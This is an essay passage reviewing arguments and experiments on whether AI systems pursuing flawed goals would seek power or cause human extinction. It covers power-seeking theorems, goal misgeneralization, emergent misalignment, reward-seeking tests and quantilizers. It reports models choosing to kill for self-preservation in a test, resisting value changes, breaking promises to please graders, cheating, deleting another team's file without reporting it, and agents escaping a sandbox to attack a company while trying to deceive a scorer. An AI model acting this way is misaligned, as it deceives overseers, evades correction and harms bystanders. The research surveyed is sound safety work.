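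The standard reply to this dependence on the machine is that, for the Solomonoff prior, evidence eventually outweighs it. This simplicity prior over sequences of data adds up the weights of all the programs that produce a given sequence. Two such priors built on different machines can make completely different predictions. After a long run of zeros, one may predict another zero and the other a one. But as both are updated on more of the same sequence, the largest difference between their predictions almost surely shrinks to zero. The choice of machine only gives some hypotheses a head start, and a head start of 20 bits, for example, is outweighed once the evidence favours a rival by more than 2^20 to 1.

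Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, grants this but points out that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior. Anyone who wants to use it has to approximate it, and the approximations need not converge. The reason goes back to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction method that a computer can carry out, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing the next bit to be the one the method assigns the lower probability. The method never does better than guessing on this sequence and gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Two approximations can rule out different sequences in this way, and shared evidence may then push them towards total disagreement. Defenders of the prior therefore have to give up either guaranteed convergence or computability.

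Even the ideal prior would be of little help in forecasting AI catastrophes. Convergence requires evidence that distinguishes between the hypotheses, and the catastrophic proxies have, by definition, passed the same test as the good ones. More tests of the same kind would not remove any advantage the prior gave to some proxies over others. Observing how a very strong optimizer behaves would remove it, but people want the forecast before then.

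### Shuffling the rewards

If no single measure stands out, perhaps a result can hold for every goal at once. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) looked for such a result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, for agents that move through a finite set of states and collect a reward in each. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards discounted at some rate. They take any one reward function and consider its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states, instead of spreading probability over all reward functions.

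Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures, and a second action leads to a set that contains a copy of the first set with some states relabelled. Under some further conditions, at least as many permutations of any reward function make the second action optimal as make the first optimal. Being shut down usually leaves an agent in a single state forever, so most permutations favour avoiding it. For example, suppose an agent that cares only about the long run can either be shut down or settle in one of three rooms, and each of these four outcomes has a different reward. The agent will prefer to be shut down in only a quarter of the permutations.

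In the switch world, this method gives the same answer as the uniform measure. Suppose an agent can reach any of the 2^60 outcomes, and take any reward function with a single best outcome. Across the function's permutations, the best outcome lands on each state equally often, so humans are alive in it in one of every 2^20 permutations. This calculation assumes no probability distribution over goals, but it replaces a count of states with a count of permutations. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" gives every permutation equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice.

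Shuffling also destroys a goal's pattern. A reward for every switch in the up position is a simple goal, but nearly all of its permutations scatter the same rewards over the outcomes without any pattern. Arbital excludes these patternless goals because no agent could feasibly pursue them.

The result is different for goals with many equally good outcomes. If 2^30 outcomes tie for first, as they do for the target in the switch world, a random permutation of the goal will on average place 1,024 outcomes with living humans in that tie. It will almost always place at least one there, so an agent could achieve the goal perfectly while keeping people alive. Whether it would do so depends on how it breaks ties, which the theorem does not cover.

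Turner and colleagues assume that the agent sees its whole environment and behaves optimally, neither of which is usual for trained systems. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers anyone else. Their appendix includes a small environment in which one action leads to more power, as they define it, but is optimal only a third of the time. In May 2023, Turner added a note to an earlier post on the same theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment." His main complaint is that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

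Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how easily the count changes. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour going there. In the example with three rooms, 997 ways of counting sheep would raise the share of permutations that favour the harmless option from 25% to 99.7%.

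One could accept this result, but then designers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. One could instead object that a sensible agent would see hardly any difference between counting one sheep and another. Thorstad has some sympathy for this objection, but it abandons the method, because if the agent values all of Dreamland alike, permutations that give Dreamland's states very different rewards are irrelevant. This is another form of the problem of coarse categories, since nothing important should depend on whether a model represents shutdown as one state or a thousand.

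Thorstad's other main objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on permutations of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make this person a robber, so half of the permutations favour crime. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share to three quarters, but the person is no more dangerous than before. The number of permutations would matter only if the process that formed this person's values could easily have produced the other permutations.

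### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw, and asks what would follow. He calls the agent Sia and represents her desires with a function that assigns a numerical value to each possible world. He assumes that every world has the same expected value, that each world's value is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount, and that learning the values of some worlds reveals nothing about the values of the rest.

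Under these conditions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer any act A to another act B as she is to prefer B to A, however the decision is set up. If her only options are to exterminate humanity or leave it alone, the chance of extermination is one half. Humanity's chance of survival is therefore also one half, rather than one in a million, because this calculation counts acts instead of outcomes.

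With more than two options, Sia can favour some over others, but only to a limited degree. If n acts are available and each leads to its own set of worlds, every act has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being her choice. That is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. The bound applies equally to every act, including terrible ones. It also depends on how many acts we distinguish. If we count a thousand slightly different ways of killing everyone and one way of sparing them, the guaranteed minimum chance that she spares them is only 1/2^1000.

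Gallow finds three tendencies in Sia's choices. If the values of all worlds follow the same bell curve, she leans towards acts that leave less to chance. Our uncertainty about how much she will value an act is proportional to

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability that act A leads to world W. An act certain to lead to one world has a score of 1. An act spread evenly over 100 worlds has a score of 0.1, because the good and bad surprises among them largely cancel out. High-scoring acts are more often the best available and also more often the worst. If one of three acts is certain and the other two spread over an enormous number of worlds, the certain one is her choice almost half the time and each of the others about a quarter of the time.

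She also leans towards keeping her desires. If changing them would commit her future self to one prize, while keeping them leaves her free to choose between two others, then keeping them gives her access to two of the three possible outcomes. When the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

The remaining tendency is towards acts that allow more choices later. If Sia can take only one of ten different prizes, shown one per day, she takes the first only about a tenth of the time, since one of the nine she has yet to see is usually better. Gallow stresses that this isn't a drive to stay alive. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and if she survives the round she gets the same choice again. If she can commit to a plan, she is more likely to play than to take the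 safe option, other things being equal, because more plans begin with playing. In replies to readers, Gallow adds that Sia's desires could even be satisfied in worlds where she never existed, as some people wish they had never been born.

None of this does much to show that Sia would cause human extinction. Humans might threaten Sia's desires or limit her later choices, but a world with other agents may also give her more decisions to make than an empty one. An attempt to kill everyone could leave much to chance, since its result would depend on how people fought back. Gallow concludes that the three tendencies give some reason for worry but do not make catastrophe the default result.

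Critics object mainly to the condition that the worlds' values are independent. An agent that values a world with a billion paperclips would presumably value the same world with one more about as much. If similar worlds have similar values, the high and low values of an act's possible outcomes no longer cancel out, and the advantage of acts that leave less to chance shrinks. Other readers object that the decisions Gallow models include nothing like gathering resources, which can improve many later outcomes at once.

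### Power over every outcome

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney drops the independence condition. He defines power as the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can bring about. His random agent maximizes expected utility and breaks ties at random. The distribution of its utility function must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utility functions, and give zero probability to valuing every outcome equally. Tarsney then compares pairs of positions in which one gives the agent more power than the other.

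| What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|--|--|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | More than half the time |
| The same, with room to adjust each of those lotteries in every direction | Almost always |
| A copy of the other position's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least half the time |
| The same copy, with room to adjust each lottery in every direction | More than half the time |

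These results support several familiar claims. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so it can get whatever would have happened if it had died, as well as many other outcomes. Free information also adds options without removing any, because an agent can always ignore it. However, real choices rarely match the cases in the table, since most close off some possibilities while opening others.

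Tarsney proves that no complete, general ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. In an example with ten possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the other nine gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Which position most agents would choose therefore depends on whether they are easy or hard to please, and Tarsney's three conditions leave that open.

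The predictions are firmer when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer would prefer a different position, and many would accept large sacrifices or risks to reach this one or something close to it. If future AI systems live among many other agents and none can get near absolute power, Tarsney thinks the theorems may be of little help in predicting what they will do. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else. States also seek power but seldom wipe out all rival states, perhaps because they care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

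Power in Tarsney's sense isn't necessarily a contest. If several friends are ordering a pizza together and each would give in to anyone who asked for something different, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also try to take it from others.

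Suppose, though, that a random agent did gain absolute power over the switch world. Because the distribution treats all outcomes alike, the agent is equally likely to choose any of the 2^60 combinations, and the chance that humans survive is again about one in a million. If we instead describe the same world by the number of survival switches in the right position, the agent is equally likely to choose any of the 21 counts, and the chance is 1/21. Treating all outcomes alike was meant to express ignorance about the agent's goals, but the chance of survival depends on which list of outcomes we use. Tarsney offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems are random in this sense, and says they could be close enough to human values that any power the systems gained would do no harm.

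## Whether the goals training produces are unrelated to human survival

Theorems about random agents treat all outcomes alike, but developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random. They train a neural network to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then adjust it using human ratings and automatic scores. Experiments on trained systems can partly test whether the independence assumption holds for the resulting goals.

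### Two views of what training does

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. Natural selection could shape human motives only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, adjusts all of a network's parameters directly. Barnett and his coauthors think it works more like learning in a brain, so its results are easier to predict. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. If AI systems acquire values this way, their goals will probably involve people, because the material they learn from is full of references to people.

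Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of alien drives. For example, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic invented, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler." Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human; Hitler, for instance, was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare, even though millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered.

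The opposing view is that training checks behaviour only on the cases developers include, and many different goals would lead to the same behaviour in those cases. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 essay, applies this to AI systems that could do years of original research, such as finding a cure for cancer. Nobody could tell such a system in advance which steps to take, so it would have to aim at an outcome and work out for itself how to overcome unforeseen obstacles. It would also keep learning as it worked, which would take it further from anything its developers had checked.

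*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a finite set of examples fits vastly more wrong rules than right ones, so some errors will remain however large the models become. This counting argument alone is open to the parody about networks that only memorize. But the paper also gives a causal reason to expect errors, which is that networks favour simple patterns and so learn shortcuts. For instance, an image classifier may learn to recognize insects by the leaves behind them, and then fail when an insect appears somewhere else.

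Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, one could suspect a coworker who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. However, we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about what motivates other people, and what motivates an AI is the question in dispute.

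How systems fail outside training is better evidence. If training picked goals at random from all those that fit its examples, systems trained in the same way would fail in unrelated ways, and few of their goals would have anything to do with people. If training instead produced goals that were distorted versions of human concerns, the failures would resemble something in the training material or the rewards.

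### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

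To see what the agent was aiming for, researchers let it pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Another part of the system, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in the test, and more variation increased the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to collect them anywhere. Training produced the intended rule even though a vast number of odd rules would also have fitted those levels.

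The fix worked because the researchers knew which feature to vary. It was also harder in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. An agent that had always found the cheese in one corner kept using location as a guide until the researchers varied the cheese's position over a fairly large region.

Other tests suggest that networks tend to learn some goals over others. After learning to reach a yellow line, an agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and picked the gem 89% of the time. Another learned to collect keys in a game that rewarded it only for opening chests. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although it could use only half.

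None of these goals looks like a random draw. But a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), found that an agent trained in the original way reached the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, only about 3.6 percentage points above the baseline for accidental contact. Even that small advantage may have come from avoiding hazards. When pursuing the agent's goal no longer led to the coin, the goal was almost unrelated to it, though it is easy to see where the goal came from. The independence assumption can therefore be nearly true even when a goal is far from random.

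### A character the model already had

A failure can also be much broader than the training that caused it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave finished language models further training on insecure computer code. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models sometimes claimed that humans should be enslaved.

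Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original emergent misalignment experiment trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of person who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

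Nadaf tested this idea on a model with about 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, he gave it the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. The differences in the model's internal activity followed similar patterns across four unrelated subjects, including code and sports. Suppressing these patterns during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

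This suggests that the fine-tuning brought out a character the model could already represent. The evidence is limited, though, because suppressing the patterns also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, and because the experiment can't show whether the patterns came from human writing or from the company's later training. In this model, the security-course version didn't reduce misaligned answers either. It produced them at a rate of 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the plain insecure code.

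Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They had little success using different learning schedules to produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misbehaviour because different fine-tunes can go wrong in different ways. It also notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

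A goal drawn at random from a vast space would hardly ever involve enslaving people. This failure looks much more like the behavior of a villain from human fiction or history, which supports Barnett and colleagues' claim that the drives are human. It gives less support to the hope that people would survive, because a villain who wants slaves needs people alive but one who wants revenge may not.

Training data can also influence a model in ways that nobody can detect by reading the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. So even if training data largely determine an AI's goals, its developers may not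 be able to predict those goals by reading the data.

### What models say a life is worth

Researchers can also study language models' preferences by having them choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this with many pairs of outcomes and calculated the utilities that best explained the choices. OpenAI's GPT-4o was willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some people. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

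These values are disturbing, but they are about people. They also become more alike as models grow more capable, including across model families. Values drawn independently at random from a huge space would not agree in this way. The researchers suspect the values converge because the models are trained on overlapping data.

Larger models were also generally more opposed to gaining power by force, though some capable ones were exceptions. But larger models were less willing to have their own values changed. If such a model had slightly wrong values, its developers might find them harder to correct.

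To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve to the model's choices:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives in a group, and a and b are constants for that group. The curve often fitted very well. It implies that going from one life to a thousand is worth as much as going from eight million to eight billion. If it held over that whole range, eight million survivors would preserve about 70% of the difference in utility between one living person and eight billion. An optimizer with these values would have a reason to keep some people alive, but could let almost everyone die if it gained enough elsewhere.

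That calculation extrapolates the curve much further than survey answers justify. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with their highest calculated utility a little over 60% of the time. The study shows that human concerns strongly shape the models' stated preferences, but not that a model with great power would act on those preferences.

### Working for the grader

Reinforcement learning on tasks could also give models the goal of getting a high score from whatever grades their work. A model with this goal behaves identically to one that wants what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two.

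Researchers used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

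| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|--|--|--|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the later stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. In a separate test, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

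The goal is an understandable distortion, because every task in such training has a grader, just as every original CoinRun level had a right-hand end. But developers can't easily remove it by varying the tasks, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full reward on every new task too, so training doesn't penalize it. Højmark and colleagues note that, in the extreme, such a model might try to seize control of the reward process. Many graders are computer programs, so a model could get high scores in a world without people.

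In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results across the full range.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
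|--|--|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), but the highest rate is still nearly 80 times the lowest. An astronomical number of goals would fit the training examples of every model in the table, so that number can't explain the difference. The way companies train and adjust their models probably explains much of it. A low rate is good news about behaviour, but it could come from a model whose goal is to do the job properly or from one that has learned to expect a grader to punish cheating.

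In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The agent's goal was an ordinary human one, but it left out the other team's file, which is the kind of omission that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes.

Some agents have learned enough about human rules to discuss them but cheat anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts to cheat in its own tests, though it hadn't prompted any model to do so. Its automated monitor can miss cases, so the actual rates may be higher than reported. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but treated its own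 case as an exception, as people often do.

AI agents trying to get a better score can also do damage outside the test. Faisal recounts how OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

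### Evidence that would change minds

The experiments are strong evidence that training doesn't pick goals at random. They are much weaker evidence about human survival, because none of these systems could rearrange the world to suit its goal. A model that answers questions or writes code leaves nearly everything people need untouched, whatever its goal. Even if very little concern for people would be enough to save them, it would have to be concern for keeping them alive, and a system that seeks their approval or obedience won't necessarily have that.

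"Human drives" is also a broad category. People have been generous and have committed massacres, so almost any behaviour towards humans would fit it. The opposing view is equally hard to test if its defenders treat every friendly answer as something the AI learned to say. To make its view testable, each side would have to name results that it doesn't expect.

The view that training could produce almost any goal would be less plausible if, after much more reinforcement learning, models from several companies kept protecting people's lives in a test like the one Højmark and colleagues devised, even when they believed the grader rewarded the opposite. The evidence would be stronger if the models did so in unfamiliar situations where they had real power and saw no sign of a test.

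Barnett and colleagues should become less confident if models with full safety training dropped their concern for people when they believed no grader rewarded it, and if more capable models did so more often. There would be more direct evidence against their account of where goals come from if developers repeatedly trained capable models on the same human data and each run produced a different long-term aim with no recognizable connection to the data or the rewards.

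## How much optimization the argument needs

An AI whose goal ignores people would still leave them unharmed if it pursued that goal too weakly to affect anything they need. Most versions of the argument avoid this issue by describing unlimited optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the state in which the proxy can't increase any further, and Cross and colleagues' catastrophic proxies lead to disaster as the optimizer's strength grows without bound. To forecast what a particular AI would do, we also need to know how much optimization toward its goal would be dangerous and whether the AI is capable of that much.

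### Extinction in the limit

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, because it concerns only the extreme, and take no side on whether it is true. The word "virtually" allows for exceptions, such as the goal of shutting down immediately, which extra optimization does not help achieve.

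The argument they treat as representative has four steps:

1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness and being alive are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
2. An AI with a flawed goal has reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. Such disruption, taken to the extreme, would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. The AI might also kill people early to stop them from interfering.
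4. Restrictions on the AI will fail by default if it is powerful enough, because the real world offers many ways around them.

None of these steps involves counting states or goals. The weakest inference is probably from step 1 to step 2, since a flawed goal can still require living people, like the goal of maximizing the happiness they report.

### What a model would have to include

Kovarik and colleagues ask what a mathematical model would need to test this argument. They compare the problem to a dispute about a rocket aimed at the Moon. If a critic says the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't settle the matter, however accurate in other respects. Each step of the extinction argument likewise gives a condition that any informative model must meet, and Kovarik and colleagues add two general conditions.

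Consider a simple gridworld, a toy environment common in AI research. An agent has a limited number of moves to collect coins on a board of 25 squares. One square holds a red button, and stepping on it represents human extinction.

| Condition | Does the gridworld meet it? |
|--|--|
| The designers mainly wanted a reasonably accurate model of the real problem | No, they drew it to illustrate a point |
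| The things people care about are not basic elements of the model | No, human survival is a label on one square |
| The agent can modify or dismantle almost any part of the environment | No, it can only move and pick up coins |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | Yes, though only because of the label |
| The agent has some way around restrictions | No, the rules of the game fix its moves, and nothing on the board can change the rules |
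| Experts can find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal | Yes, by checking every route |

A perfect optimizer kills everyone if the best route to the coins crosses the button, but if the designers move the button to an empty corner, nobody dies, however well the agent plans. The result depends on where the designers put the button, so it is no evidence about whether pursuing a flawed goal in the real world would lead to extinction.

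A model that fails the last condition can still be useful for experiments, but nobody can prove much about it. A perfect simulation of the real world would meet every condition except this one. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model that meets all the other conditions will be too complex to analyse rigorously. Experiments in the real world might require ever more powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the hypothesis is true. They conclude that the process by which AI would cause human extinction, if it is real, might be undetectable with current scientific methods.

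*Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts by Kovarik, applies this to people who doubt the risk because nobody has described it rigorously. If a rigorous model is out of reach whether or not the risk is real, its absence is poor evidence of safety. But the argument's defenders also lack a proof, and the claim about complexity is a conjecture. Simple models may still help with individual steps of the argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model treats what people value as basic quantities, so it can't test the whole argument, but it shows why an optimizer would take resources from whatever its goal leaves out.

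### Every goal, or every level

Kovarik also separates two claims that are easy to confuse:

- For every flawed goal, there is some level of optimization at which pursuing it kills everyone.
- There is some level of optimization at which pursuing any flawed goal kills everyone.

Suppose there are infinitely many flawed goals, numbered from 1, and goal number n becomes lethal at 10n bits of optimization power. Every goal then has a lethal level, but no single level is lethal for all of them, because some goal always has a higher threshold. If there were only a thousand goals, 10,000 bits would be lethal for all of them, assuming that a goal stays lethal above its threshold. But keeping an AI below 10,000 bits would not make it safe if it had goal number 1, which is already lethal at 10 bits.

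A useful forecast therefore has to show, for a particular goal, how much optimization it takes before further optimization does harm, before the result is worse than no optimization, and before people die. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty start at three units each, and people need at least one unit of beauty to survive. The three thresholds come after about 47%, 80% and 94% of the possible gain in the proxy. A wide gap between the first harm and the fatal level would give people a warning and some time to correct the goal.

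These thresholds also depend on the default distribution. In Cross and colleagues' railway junction example, if all four states are equally likely by default, any amount of optimization for the flawed proxy is worse than none. If the crash instead has a default probability of one in a million, optimizing for the proxy is worse than not optimizing only when the strength k exceeds about 117.

Someone can accept the weak version and still expect people to survive. The fatal levels of optimization might be out of reach in practice, or people might keep correcting an AI's goal before the AI reaches those levels.

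### Choosing at random from the best actions

Marklund and colleagues proved that a little optimization can be better than none even with a crude proxy, but their theorem doesn't establish how much is safe. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design with a numerical guarantee, called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

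Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions and q is one tenth. The quantilizer chooses among the best 100, so each of these has a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/1,000, and the other 900 have none. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the general rule. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

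Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a)

So the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. If an action drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, and q is one in a thousand, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in a million. The bound holds even if the flawed goal ranks every deadly action at the top. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing among the same actions gives a better guarantee when all we know about the harm is its average under the base distribution.

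We can express the bound in bits of optimization power. Choosing an action from the top thousandth of the base distribution takes at least about 10 bits, and each further bit of selection doubles the limit on harm. If the base harm is one in a billion, the guarantee becomes useless after about 30 bits.

People may well want more optimization than this. A quantilizer with q at one in a thousand performs roughly as well as the best of a thousand human attempts. If only one attempt in a trillion would succeed at a very hard task, q would have to be about one in a trillion to make success likely. The bound on the chance of extinction would then be 1,000, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

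### Why the base distribution matters

How much protection the guarantee gives depends on the base distribution. Suppose a quantilizer in the sixty-switch world draws its actions from a uniform distribution over all the outcomes. Humans survive in only about one in a million of them, so harm is almost certain even before the quantilizer optimizes. If its goal concerns only its own thirty switches, the chance of human survival stays at about one in a million, whatever q is. The same design is safe when the base is ordinary human behaviour, because that behaviour starts in a world where people are alive and very rarely destroys it.

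*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base in a wider study of which decision rules lead agents to seek power. In other settings, choosing uniformly at random can be safe. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that visits every state and then settles at random in one whose observed reward is high. If 1,000 states appear to give a high reward and 10 of these readings are false, the agent has only a 1% chance of settling in a bad state. This works when good states greatly outnumber deceptive ones, but according to the counting argument, the states in which humans live have no such majority.

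*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Confirming with 95% confidence, by observation alone, that the base harm is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a disaster. The essay also warns that lowering q may keep improving results until a failure, which may be sudden.

Another worry is that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if its base distribution gives this a very low probability. But AI developers try to build powerful optimizers all the time, so a distribution copied from their behaviour might not give it a low probability.

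Quantilizers also behave badly when they make many choices in a row. Suppose a plan to seize power has three steps, each of which a person would take once in a thousand opportunities, so the base probability of the whole plan is one in a billion. If the quantilizer chooses each step separately with q at one in a thousand, and each of these steps ranks highest, it is certain to carry out the whole plan. Choosing among complete plans with the same q would keep the probability at or below one in a million, but that requires a trustworthy distribution over complete plans.

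Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately flawed goals. In one, the agent was supposed to hop as far and as long as it could without falling over, but it was rewarded for leaning forward. In all three games, agents that fully optimized the flawed goal scored well on it but badly on the true goal, and quantilizers did better on the true goal. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the recorded human play only in the hopping game, with q at 0.01.

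Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a pinball game, where the theoretical guarantee applied because the flawed goal could only overrate performance. Carey had recordings of just 380 games, so the best 1% was about four games, which is little to learn from. Carey also proved that either imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than quantilization when a goal can overrate performance only up to some limit but can underrate it by any amount.

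### Measured overoptimization

Developers of language models already limit optimization in a related way. After training a proxy called a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, they adjust the language model to score well on it, but restrict how far the model may move from its original behaviour. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

K = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/D(a))

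Here D(a) is the original probability of an answer and P(a) is its new probability. A quantilizer's K is at most log(1/q), but a small K doesn't give the quantilizer's guarantee, because it limits an average rather than each ratio P(a)/D(a). A K of only about 0.2 bits is enough to raise the probability of a disastrous action from one in a billion to one in a hundred, with all the others scaled down to match, which multiplies the expected harm from that action by ten million.

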